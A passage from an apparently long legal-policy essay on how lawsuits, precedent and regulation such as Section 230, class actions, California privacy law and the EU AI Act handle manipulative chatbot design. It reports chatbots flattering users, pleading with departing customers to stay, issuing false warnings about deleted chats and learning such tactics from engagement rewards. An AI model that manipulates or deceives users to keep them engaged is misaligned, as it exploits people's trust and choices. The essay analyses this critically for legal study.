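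State governments joined in later, with Florida suing OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of promising safety while selling a harmful product. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. The eight complaints share long identical passages, but the states filed them separately, so nine state courts may now give different answers to many of the same questions. Private plaintiffs filed more suits in the same week as the eight states, including one, brought with help from Tech Justice Law (2026), over the death of a 15-year-old.

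### The free speech defense

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim in *Garcia*. According to AEI, a think tank, the company's motion cited many cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive the characters' messages. Conway accepted that the company could assert this right on its users' behalf, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

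At that stage, she would not accept that the messages were speech. The companies had compared them to dialogue in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she thought they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett wrote that a company expresses itself when it programs an algorithm to remove posts supporting a certain view, but she was less sure that it does so when it asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts those are.

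Goldman calls Conway's doubt plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition, and the only real question is who is speaking. The free-speech group FIRE also argued that she departed from a well-established tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Both seem right that chatbot output is speech in some sense. If it were not, a government could ban chatbots from criticizing it, and their users could not object under the First Amendment.

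But speech can still give rise to liability, as it does in fraud and defamation. Garcia made a similar argument in the alternative. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she called the messages "probabilistic computations" but added that speech that furthers harmful conduct has no protection anyway. The Supreme Court gives misleading advertising no protection and truthful advertising less protection than political speech. The First Amendment would therefore not protect the companion chatbot's false warning about deleted chats. It might give substantial protection to the chatbot's truthful pleading, which is also the conduct that fraud, duress and undue influence are least likely to cover.

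Under Barrett's distinction, a company that wrote its chatbot's pleas would have a stronger claim to be expressing itself than a company whose chatbot learned to plead in training. But injury law normally treats deliberate conduct as worse, so the same evidence of intent could strengthen both the plaintiff's claim and the company's defense.

### Section 230

The second main defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the person it harms can sue the user but generally not the website.

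A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection, because its own system composes the replies. The developer could argue that the content came from the training text or the user's prompts. Users also design some of Character.AI's characters, though Garcia alleged that these depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. The court did not rule on Section 230 in its *Garcia* order.

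Section 230 and free speech defenses are hard to combine because a company using Section 230 has to say that the words came from someone else, while its strongest free speech argument is that the words are its own expression. Goldman thinks this may be why Character Technologies emphasized its users' right to listen, which let it avoid saying whether it was the publisher.

### The social media cases

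Plaintiffs answer both defenses by saying that they object to the product's design rather than its content. Lawyers developed this argument in the nearest precedent for the chatbot cases, the suits accusing social media companies of addicting young people.

In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling hundreds of these claims in federal court in California, criticized both sides' "all or nothing" approach and considered each alleged defect separately in her *Order granting and denying in part*. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds, but she allowed claims about weak age checks and obstacles to deleting an account. Such obstacles are a familiar dark pattern, so her ruling is some help to a customer whose chatbot blocks her from cancelling.

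The first jury verdict came in a state case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M., who said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child because of their attention-grabbing design. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) describes the breach as a failure to warn users of the risks. The jury did not have to find that the apps were defective products, so the verdict supports design-defect claims only indirectly.

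On June 9 Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She found ample evidence for the verdict and for punitive damages, and rejected the First Amendment and Section 230 defenses (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes her finding that the jury could consider Instagram's design features "a substantial factor" in the harm. An important part of her reasoning was that the jurors had heard repeated instructions not to consider content (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026).

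Meta told MediaPost that the plaintiffs were trying to "improperly circumvent" both protections (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (630 KHOW, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). A ruling by the appeals court would bind California's trial courts, including the one handling the coordinated OpenAI cases, so the appeal may matter more to chatbot developers than the verdict does. In California's suit against TikTok, another judge has tentatively agreed that Section 230 does not bar claims about addictive design (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026).

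The largest case was settled before a verdict. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it designed features to addict children and hid the danger. The trial opened before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in August 2026, and the parties settled the following week, after the head of Instagram had begun to testify. The agreement covers claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The $17 billion settlement equals about a month of Meta's revenue.

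Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and limit the display of "like" counts. Sorace (2026), in *Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook, Instagram addict children*, also mentions a night mode. Nearly all these changes would work the same way whatever the children were reading or watching, as remedies for a design claim should. The settlement sets no precedent, but it gives lawyers a list of alternative designs that a large company has agreed to build.

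### When the design consists of words

One way to test whether a complaint concerns design is to ask whether the feature would have the same effect with different content. A notification at three in the morning wakes a child whether it is about football or fashion. Some chatbot features pass this test, including the age check, the daily time limit and the row of dots that makes a character seem to be typing. A chatbot's plea for a departing customer to stay does not pass, because the feature consists entirely of its words.

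Goldman considers the distinction illusory. He argues that nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does, and that design choices are a form of expression. He cites an Illinois ruling that dismissed claims about the game platform Roblox, in which the judge thought "addictive" was another word for engaging. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. That argument weakened weeks after the *Garcia* order, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages, though it did not approve such checks for every kind of app.

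A plaintiff could answer Goldman by locating the defect in an earlier decision. Suppose a company trained its companion chatbot with a reward for longer conversations. People at the company chose that reward, it favored no particular message, and they could have chosen another. Internal documents could prove all of this without any chat transcripts. This is probably the best version of the design argument in chatbot cases, and it also fits Carroll and colleagues' account of manipulation, which starts from a system's incentives.

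The difficulty returns when the plaintiff tries to prove harm. A chatbot rewarded for long conversations might joke in one chat and plead desperately in another, and only the pleading is a plausible ground for complaint, so the jury would have to read the transcript. A judge could hardly tell jurors in *Raine* to ignore what ChatGPT wrote, the way Kuhl could tell the Los Angeles jurors to ignore what K.G.M. had watched.

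The design argument therefore works well for the features around a conversation but poorly for the conversation itself. Courts that want to regulate the conversation would do better to admit that they are judging words and ask whether those words were false, threatening or otherwise wrongful under existing law. That would be more honest than calling a sentence a design feature, but it would bring back the gaps in existing law.

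### From grave injuries to ordinary choices

These cases settle little about the steering of users' choices. One federal trial judge has held that a chatbot app can be a product for some purposes, and one jury has found two social media companies negligent in a case about addiction. Nearly all the private suits over chatbots concern death, violence, delusion or serious illness, and hardly any concern consumer decisions such as buying the wrong product or keeping a subscription for another month.

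Such a person could not recover under product liability law anyway, because the economic loss rule generally bars claims for lost money alone. Florida's highest court abandoned the rule for most other claims in 2013 but kept it for product liability. The customer who paid for an extra month after the companion chatbot pleaded with them could therefore prove that the chatbot's pleading was a design defect and that a better design was available, and still recover nothing for that month.

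Two of the smaller claims in *Garcia* do not depend on a physical injury and could be more useful to her. On the unjust enrichment claim, Conway declined to find that access to the app was adequate compensation for Sewell's data, which the company had allegedly used to hold his attention. Goldman objects that courts do not normally ask whether a bargain was adequate, and that almost every business uses customer data to encourage repeat business. His objection is persuasive for adults, but Sewell was a minor, and his mother had disclaimed any contract he made.

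The deceptive-practices claim depended on an allegation that Sewell believed the characters were real. An adult who knows she is talking to software could not make that allegation. The complaint also described characters that posed as licensed therapists, but Conway noted that it contained no allegation that Sewell believed they were licensed. Even in a case about a child's death, the judge looked for a false belief and not just emotional pressure.

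A Florida pastor's suit comes closer to ordinary advice. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The chatbot allegedly steered a decision that he was free to make. A ruling for him might help people who follow a chatbot's bad advice about money, but a court could easily distinguish their cases because his injury was nearly fatal.

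The state suits against OpenAI may do more to define unfair steering. They include financial harms such as poor tax advice, and their theory of manipulation does not depend on any one user's death. If one reaches judgment, a court may have to decide whether a company acts unfairly by making a chatbot flattering so that people keep using it.

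## Why precedent may fall behind model behaviour

The remaining two of the five premises in Dickinson's argument are that enough disputes reach a reasoned ruling early enough to matter, and that a ruling on one design guides courts, companies and regulators on the next. Both are already somewhat hard to satisfy for web pages, and they are harder to satisfy for chatbots.

### Four obstacles to private lawsuits

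Much of the evidence against the premise about rulings comes from Dickinson himself. In *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, he describes four kinds of online business that customers rarely manage to sue.

"Fly-by-nighters" conceal who they are or operate from abroad. Cross-border complaints made up less than 1% of fraud reports in 1996 and more than 10% in 2023, with a median loss between $141 and $511. To recover the money, a victim would have to identify the company, persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, and collect overseas.

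"Nickel-and-dimers" take too little from each customer to justify a lawsuit. Turbo Solutions charged $1,500 for worthless credit repair, and Dickinson thinks even that sum is too small to attract a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings. The woman whose companion chatbot talked her out of canceling has lost one month's fee, perhaps $10.

"User-interface shapeshifters" change their screens so often that customers cannot easily sue together. In a class action, one customer sues on behalf of everyone who suffered the same wrong, which can make many small losses worth a lawyer's time. But federal rules require class members to share questions of law or fact. Users in two regions may have seen different screens, and the same user may have seen a different one a week later.

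"Calculated arbitrators" write terms that send each customer to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. A 2019 study by Imre Szalai, which Dickinson cites, estimated that such agreements covered more than 60% of online sales in the United States. Of the Fortune 100 companies, 81 used arbitration agreements with consumers and 78 also barred class actions. Arbitrators usually decide in private and their decisions bind no court, so these disputes create no precedent. Horton (2024) expects that companies and arbitration providers may soon replace some human arbitrators with AI systems. An AI system might then decide in private whether another AI system had treated a customer fairly.

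Customers suing a companion chatbot's operator may well face several of these obstacles at once, since it charges little, uses an arbitration clause and gives every customer a different conversation. The differences between conversations matter less if the company instructed its chatbot to plead with everyone who tried to leave, or rewarded it for renewals during training, because either practice would be common to the whole class. The company could even use its logs to identify who received a plea, whereas most websites cannot identify who saw an old screen. But each customer would still have her own reasons for staying, and in a class action for damages the shared questions must outweigh the individual ones.

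Dickinson is too pessimistic in saying that lawyers' fees are typically unavailable under state consumer-protection law. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, one of the statutes under which Katherine Chabolla sued ClassPass, requires a losing company to pay the customer's lawyers. Some small claims are therefore worth bringing if the customer can avoid arbitration.

### Filings, rulings and settlements

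Edgeworth Economics' *Deciphering Dark Pattern Litigation from an Economic Perspective* (2024) counts 46 American cases over deceptive design filed between 2009 and 2024, or about three a year. The Federal Trade Commission brought most of them. Filings rose from 2019 on, and private plaintiffs have brought at least one class action every year since 2020. Edgeworth, a consultancy, promotes economists' analysis for such cases, so it has an interest in presenting them as a growing field that needs experts. It searched a legal database and a website on deceptive design to find the cases, and acknowledges the list may be incomplete. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of online-fraud reports the Commission receives each year.

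Filing a case doesn't guarantee a ruling. The Commission and California sued CRI Genetics, a DNA-testing company, on November 20, 2023, alleging among other things that it had posted fake reviews. The parties had an agreed order by December 11, which changed the company's conduct quickly but decided no question of law. By contrast, the Commission sued Commerce Planet in November 2009 for signing up more than 470,000 people to a paid subscription when they thought they were ordering a free kit, and the judge didn't issue a reasoned decision until June 2012.

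Settlement is especially attractive to a company that faces many similar claims. The woman with the companion chatbot stands to win about $10, while a binding ruling against pleading with customers might cost the operator millions of dollars in renewals. The operator can therefore offer her far more than her claim is worth, and she would be sensible to accept. Her lawyer must serve her interests even if the public would benefit from a precedent. In a class action, a judge must approve the settlement, but can find it fair to the class without deciding whether the design was lawful.

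The many rulings on sign-up screens may therefore be a poor guide to how often courts will rule on steering. Federal law lets a company appeal immediately if a judge refuses to order arbitration, which is how the Ninth Circuit came to decide *Chabolla* before any trial. A company that fails to get a manipulation claim dismissed usually has no such right. It must exchange evidence and prepare for trial, and many companies settle at that stage, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*.

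### Ways around the obstacles

Mass arbitration can return disputes to court by making arbitration clauses expensive for the companies that write them. The clauses usually require the company to pay most of the arbitrator's fees, often more than $1,000 a case. When a law firm files thousands of individual claims at once, the company owes those fees whether or not it did anything wrong. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers had filed more than 75,000 claims, most of them about recordings by its Alexa devices. But a mass arbitration that ends in a settlement sets no precedent.

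Companies have responded with new procedures. Ticketmaster's terms sent large groups of claims to a provider that would decide a few test cases and apply the results to the rest, as a kind of private precedent. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce this procedure, partly because it could bind customers who had no say in the test cases.

State attorneys general, such as the nine suing OpenAI, are a more promising source of rulings. A customer's arbitration clause does not bind them, and they can sue over losses that are small for each person. But states settle too, as 47 did with Meta.

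Small-claims courts avoid the cost problem, and many arbitration clauses leave customers free to use them. The tribunal decided Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada about 15 months after his grandmother's death. Lawyers around the world have discussed that decision, so a ruling can influence companies even if it binds no court. But a company could not safely assume that the next tribunal would agree with the ruling.

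These routes suggest that some disputes over chatbots will reach a reasoned ruling, but probably not many. Disputes over deaths, large sums and obvious lies will be overrepresented, while tactics that users barely resent may hardly appear in the law reports.

### One lawsuit and thirty models

Chabolla used ClassPass's sign-up screens on January 30, 2020. The company resumed charging her in 2021, and she sued in 2023. Three judges heard the appeal on September 11, 2024, and ruled on February 27, 2025, about 61 months after she had used the screens. They decided only that she did not have to arbitrate, and Crowell & Moring's *ClassPass' Petition for Rehearing Will Tell the Future of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* notes that the company asked for a rehearing before a larger panel.

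The models behind ChatGPT change much faster than precedent. The table uses dates from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and releases from CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*. The withdrawals come from Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

| Model | Arrived in ChatGPT | Left ChatGPT | Approximate life |
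|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 13, 2026 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 11, 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | June 12, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 | Early 2026 | August 2026 (planned) | 5 to 6 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | December 23, 2026 (planned) | 5 months |

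Between August 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 through six numbered models, including GPT-5.4, which is not in the table. That is about one new model every two months. At that rate, OpenAI would release about 30 models between Chabolla's purchase and the appeal ruling, about 13 of them in the 26 months or less that her case had been in court by then. If GPT-4o misled a user on the day it was released, and her case followed Chabolla's timetable, she would sue in 2027, after the model had left ChatGPT, and get an appeal ruling in June 2029.

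Counting numbered models measures change only roughly, because a new model may behave much like the last and a single model may change repeatedly under the same name. OpenAI's notes list eight changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and May 2025. One was the sycophantic update of April 2025, which was supposed to make the model "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes" and lasted four days. When OpenAI announced the August 2024 change, it admitted that it could not tell users exactly how the new responses differed.

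A long conversation may also involve more than one model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, existing conversations continued on their successors. A user who said that ChatGPT had steered her choices for a year might have dealt with five or six models in the same chat window, and a court would have to decide whether to treat them as one product.

Courts can best deal with this timetable by ruling on techniques instead of models. Dickinson compares good law to well-written computer code, which people can reuse. A holding that a company may not falsely tell departing customers that it will erase their chats tonight would apply to GPT-4o, GPT-6 and a human employee. Techniques also recur across models. The experiment in which a companion kept people talking with "one more thing" used a chatbot built on GPT-4. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce teasers such as "You'll never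 believe…", 13 days after an earlier update meant to improve the same model's tone. Although the two tactics differ, both exploit curiosity, so a sensible holding about one would give some guidance on the other.

The delay also looks shorter if we count only the time in court. Chabolla waited about three years before suing, through a pandemic. A federal judge took 11 months to rule in a class action, described by Edgeworth Economics, over how the New York Times had presented its subscription terms. He found the automatic renewal clear enough but the cancellation terms too hard to find. But until an appeals court rules, companies can keep using a technique without knowing whether they will be liable for it.

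### The missing screens in *White v. PayPal*

To apply an earlier ruling, a court must know what happened in the case before it. Companies struggle to prove this even for ordinary web pages. Users of Honey, PayPal's browser extension that searches for discount codes, allege that it promised the best codes but favored those of its partner merchants. Their complaint about steering is much like the one about the chatbot that recommends running shoes. PayPal replied that the users had agreed to arbitration, so in February 2026 a federal trial judge in California had to decide what 12 people had seen when they signed up between 2015 and 2024.

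According to Goldman's *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised*, PayPal relied heavily on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It submitted no image for 2015. For 2019 it had only the page for signing up by email, which apparently none of the plaintiffs had used. Its image for 2021 and 2022 showed no notice of any terms and did not show what came next. The 2020 page had a box for accepting the terms, but a still image could not prove that users had to tick it. The judge could read the page from 2016 to 2018, but found its text too small and pale, and doubted that users then knew what "TOS" meant. Ten of the twelve plaintiffs could stay in court, and the other two, who had joined in 2023 or 2024, had to arbitrate.

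The ticketing company Eventbrite had the same trouble in *Snow v. Eventbrite*. It told the judge that its screens had looked about the same throughout the period. Goldman's *If You Want an Enforceable Online Contract* explains that the judge did not accept this because small differences in design had decided earlier cases. *You Have to Build a Time Machine* (2020) adds that Eventbrite could not get pre-2019 versions of its mobile app to run in 2020.

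Missing records hurt PayPal and Eventbrite because a company that relies on a contract must prove that it exists. In a claim about steering, the customer has the burden of proof, so missing records would normally hurt her instead. Chatbot companies therefore have much less reason to keep old versions of their systems than website operators do to keep old screens.

The record in a chatbot case would also need to be larger. The stored text of a chat preserves most of what the user saw, which is an advantage over web pages, but it does not show why the chatbot wrote what it did. To explain that, an expert would need the operator's hidden instructions, the exact model version and its settings, anything the system had stored about the user, and any experiment the company was running on her at the time.

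Courts can order companies to preserve evidence, and the duty to preserve it begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain even chats that users had deleted, which worried many people who had no part in the dispute. Because this remedy depends on a lawsuit, it may also come too late. A company that replaces its model every few months may have discarded the old one before anyone complains.

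OpenAI does keep some retired models working. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would remain available to developers after leaving ChatGPT, with notice before any later withdrawal. An expert could give a preserved model the woman's conversation up to her farewell and generate a thousand replies. These would be good evidence of how often the model pleads, but only if the expert also had the companion app's instructions and stored memories, because without them the version of GPT-4o available to developers is a different product from the one she used.

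### Answers that vary

A notice on a web page is either there or not, but a language model's output can vary. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software usually picks at random among the likelier ones. The same farewell from a user can therefore produce a plain goodbye one day and a plea to stay the next. In De Freitas and colleagues' tests, the companion app PolyBuzz produced such pleas far more often than its rival Chai, so a court would be comparing how often each app produced them.

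Measuring how often a chatbot does something takes many trials. Suppose a chatbot pleads with users to stay in 5% of farewells. An expert who said goodbye to it 20 times would have a 36% chance of never seeing a plea, and might honestly testify that the chatbot doesn't plead. With 100 farewells, that chance falls below 1%. Repeated testing easily solves this problem if the expert can get access to the right version.

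Differences between users are harder to deal with. One product name may cover several models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), "GPT-6" meant a model called Sol for paying users in October 2026 and a model called Luna for those on the free and cheapest plans. Releasebot records that OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering on those two plans later that month but left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Users can also choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth (OpenAI, 2026), so a person who complains of excessive affection may have asked for some of it.

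The reasonable-user test works best when many people see the same design. If a chatbot has adapted to one woman's loneliness for a year, no one else has seen the resulting design. A court could instead ask how a reasonable person who had told the chatbot the same things would have understood the chatbot's plea. Courts already judge individual encounters this way, as *Odorizzi* did with the sleepless schoolteacher. But while including more facts about the woman makes the test fairer to her, it also makes the ruling less useful as a precedent, because fewer later customers will resemble her.

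Companies can also remove a behavior quickly. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more conversational by changing its standing instructions, without announcing a new model. An operator that lost a case because its system pleaded with customers could change a few sentences of its instructions overnight, then argue in the next case that the ruling concerned an obsolete product. Customers would often benefit, because the pleas would stop. The change would also suggest that a safer design had been feasible, though federal rules let a plaintiff use it to prove feasibility only if the company disputes that a safer design was feasible.

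Behavior that an operator removes may return just as easily. In *Deception by Design*, Willis (2020) argues that algorithms optimized only for profit will inevitably deceive consumers whenever deception is profitable, even if no person designed them to. If she is right, and an operator deletes an instruction to plead but continues to reward renewals, its next model may plead in different words. A ruling that prohibited the reward would therefore remain effective longer than one that prohibited particular wording.

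An earlier case can at least help establish what a company should have foreseen. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, points out that tort claims depend on foreseeability, while AI companies often claim that they cannot know how their systems reached a harmful result. That excuse becomes less credible each time a court describes a chatbot that learned to plead with users because it was rewarded for long conversations, since developers who later use such a reward have been warned, whatever model they run.

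### The conversation that never happened

A customer who wants damages must usually show that the wrongful steering probably caused her loss. The court has to judge what she would have done that evening if the model had simply said goodbye, which nobody can observe. Rerunning the old model would show what else it might have written, but not how she would have answered.

The company's own figures may not be enough for a customer to prove that a plea to stay changed her decision. Suppose that 20 in 100 departing customers change their minds after a plain goodbye and 30 in 100 after a plea. The plea keeps ten more customers, but 20 of the 30 who stayed would probably have stayed anyway, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of them is only about a third. On these figures alone, each customer would lose under the usual standard of more likely than not. As in lawsuits over drugs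 that may have caused a disease, statistics alone would be enough only if the pleas more than doubled the number who stay.

In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, 26.8% of readers who used the neutral chatbot chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those whose chatbot was told to persuade them. At least 56% of the sponsored choices in the second group were therefore due to the persuasion, so a reader from that group could meet the standard. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book. The same calculation gives at least 34%, which is not enough to meet the standard. The more deceptive design would therefore be safer for the company, because it worked on fewer people.

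In *Commerce Planet*, the judge accepted that the Commission did not have to show that every subscriber had been deceived or had got nothing from the subscription. Private plaintiffs suing under the common law usually face a stricter requirement. Edgeworth Economics suggests looking at what customers did next, since people who pause a subscription and later resume it probably want the product. That inference is reasonable for a newspaper, but someone who keeps using a companion chatbot every night may do so because they enjoy it or because the manipulation is still working.

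### Presuming carelessness

A court could respond to missing evidence by requiring the company to explain what happened. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") goes back to an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside. The court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and left the owner to explain. Modern courts generally require that the accident be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that the injured person did not cause it.

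The false warning that a company will erase a customer's chats is the most promising case for the doctrine, but still a difficult one. Careful developers also release chatbots that sometimes make false statements, so an error does not by itself suggest negligence. The company controls the model, but the customer wrote half of the conversation. A plea is even less like the barrel, since a chatbot might have learned it from novels. The economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims over lost money, could bar the woman's claim in any case.

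The doctrine's main benefit might be that companies expecting to have to explain themselves would keep their old models, instructions and test results. The doctrine would do less for precedent. If a company loses because it cannot explain what its chatbot did, other companies learn to keep records, but they don't learn which designs are unlawful.

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) compares an AI system's injury rate with the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same task, which avoids the need to look inside the system. For example, suppose human agents mislead 4% of the customers who call to cancel and chatbots mislead 2% on average. If chatbots handle a tenth of the calls, the combined rate is 3.8%, so a chatbot that misleads 3% is reasonable. Once chatbots handle nine-tenths of the calls, the combined rate falls to 2.2% and the same chatbot is negligent.

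This suits changing models because the formula can stay the same while the standard rises, and nobody has to work out why the chatbot wrote a particular sentence. Diamantis also expects it to encourage companies to release only systems that make people safer overall. His example is accidents per mile driven, where the injuries are easy to count and people agree that they are bad. To apply the formula to steering, somebody must first decide which influences count as injuries, which is the question the court started with.

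An average is also a weak standard if most of an industry behaves badly. Replika pleaded with users in nearly a third of farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' tests, yet it would pass if judged only against the five companion apps that pleaded. Since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, American courts have held that a whole industry can be careless, and a judge would have good reason to apply the same principle here.

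### What better procedure could mend

Some of these failures come from the way American courts handle small claims and evidence, and better procedure could fix them. Dickinson suggests awarding fixed damages and lawyers' fees to customers who win, and changing federal law so that arbitration clauses can no longer bar class actions, but he doubts that legislatures will act soon. Judges could make more use of their existing powers by ordering a company, early in a case, to preserve a working copy of the model with its instructions, and by letting both sides' experts test it. If the company had destroyed the model after learning of the dispute, judges could tell the jury to assume that the lost evidence would have hurt the company's case. Emergency orders could shorten the wait where the remedy is simple.

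Courts act only after someone brings them a dispute, and procedural changes cannot alter that. Fathom, an AI policy organization, objects to relying on lawsuits because they establish the standard of care only after people have been injured. The parties can also settle, and forcing them to continue for the sake of a precedent would be unfair to plaintiffs who need the money.

Courts must also decide how broad to make a holding, a difficulty that no change in procedure would remove. If a court condemns the exact words a chatbot used, the next model will use others. If it condemns "exploiting a user's loneliness", the holding will outlast many models, but designers will learn little from it. Courts found a workable middle position for sign-up screens by requiring a notice that states which click means agreement. They may do the same for false statements and obstacles to canceling, because those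 wrongs are easy to describe without referring to a particular model.

Courts are less likely to develop such a rule for pleading, because developers cannot guarantee that a chatbot will never plead and would need to know how often it may do so. Legislatures and regulators routinely set numerical limits, but a court deciding one case has little basis for choosing a number. If a court ruled that PolyBuzz broke the law by pleading in 59% of farewells, Chai, at 13.5%, would not know whether it had to change anything.

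## Combining courts with statutes, regulators and measurement

Legislatures, regulators and AI developers can make up for some of the weaknesses of private lawsuits and still leave room for case-by-case decisions. The arrangements differ in who decides what counts as manipulation, what evidence they use, and how quickly the standard can change.

### A formula from a failed bill

Many American laws on dark patterns share a phrase from the DETOUR Act, the bill whose limits on A/B testing Dickinson criticized. It would have barred large online companies from obtaining users' consent or data through interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' autonomy. Congress never passed it, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Future of Manipulative Design Regulation* traces its wording into state privacy laws. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) quotes California's version,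 which covers any interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Colorado, Connecticut and Texas have similar laws.

Because California's formula depends on effects, it could cover a chatbot that learned in training to plead with users, even though nobody at the company wanted it to. The formula also makes proving a separate injury less important, and Yi and Li count the difficulty of identifying actionable harm among the main obstacles to regulating dark patterns.

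The formula's weakness is its breadth. Every interface restricts its users' autonomy to some extent, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so whether an interface fits the formula depends almost entirely on the word "substantial". Legislatures have limited the risk by using the formula mainly in privacy laws, where consent obtained through a dark pattern is invalid. The operator of a companion chatbot might therefore violate California's privacy act if the chatbot coaxed a woman into sharing her contacts, but probably not if it coaxed her into paying for another month.

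Courts have done little to interpret California's formula. The statute leaves further definition to regulations, and customers generally cannot sue under it over dark patterns, so the state's privacy agency does most of the interpreting. Its regulations require symmetry, meaning that the more private choice may not take longer or require more steps than the less private one. In March 2025 the agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because visitors to its website needed two steps to refuse advertising cookies and only one to accept them. Designers can easily count steps on a screen, but the count is less useful for a conversation, where refusing may take only one word and still be hard.

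### European bans and their gaps

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces in broad terms, but it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. A companion app that only answers its own subscribers is probably not a platform. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the article also excludes practices covered by EU data protection law or by the directive on unfair commercial practices, which deals with most attempts to sell things to consumers.

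The directive judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer. Some scholars cited by Brenncke think this consumer is rational by definition and has no biases to exploit. On their view, a dark pattern could be exempt from Article 25 because the directive covers it, yet be lawful under the directive because a rational consumer would not have fallen for it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, disagrees and considers the directive broad enough to reach dark patterns.

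Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to chatbots. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

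The Commission published guidelines on these prohibitions in the same month. In them, it counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to do so, and it recognizes that a system may learn such techniques in training. This helps with the problem of intent in a system without a mind. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

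The requirement of significant harm makes Article 5 unsuitable for most consumer disputes, since one month's fee for a chatbot would hardly qualify. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, describes chatbots' obligations under the Act as minimal unless they engage in a prohibited practice. Enforcement is also difficult. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* points out that many harms from AI companions occur in private conversations and affect users unevenly. It argues that enforcing existing rules will be nearly impossible unless regulators can monitor manipulative features systematically.

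### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close several of these gaps. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 10 borrows heavily from Article 25 but covers every business with an online interface. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

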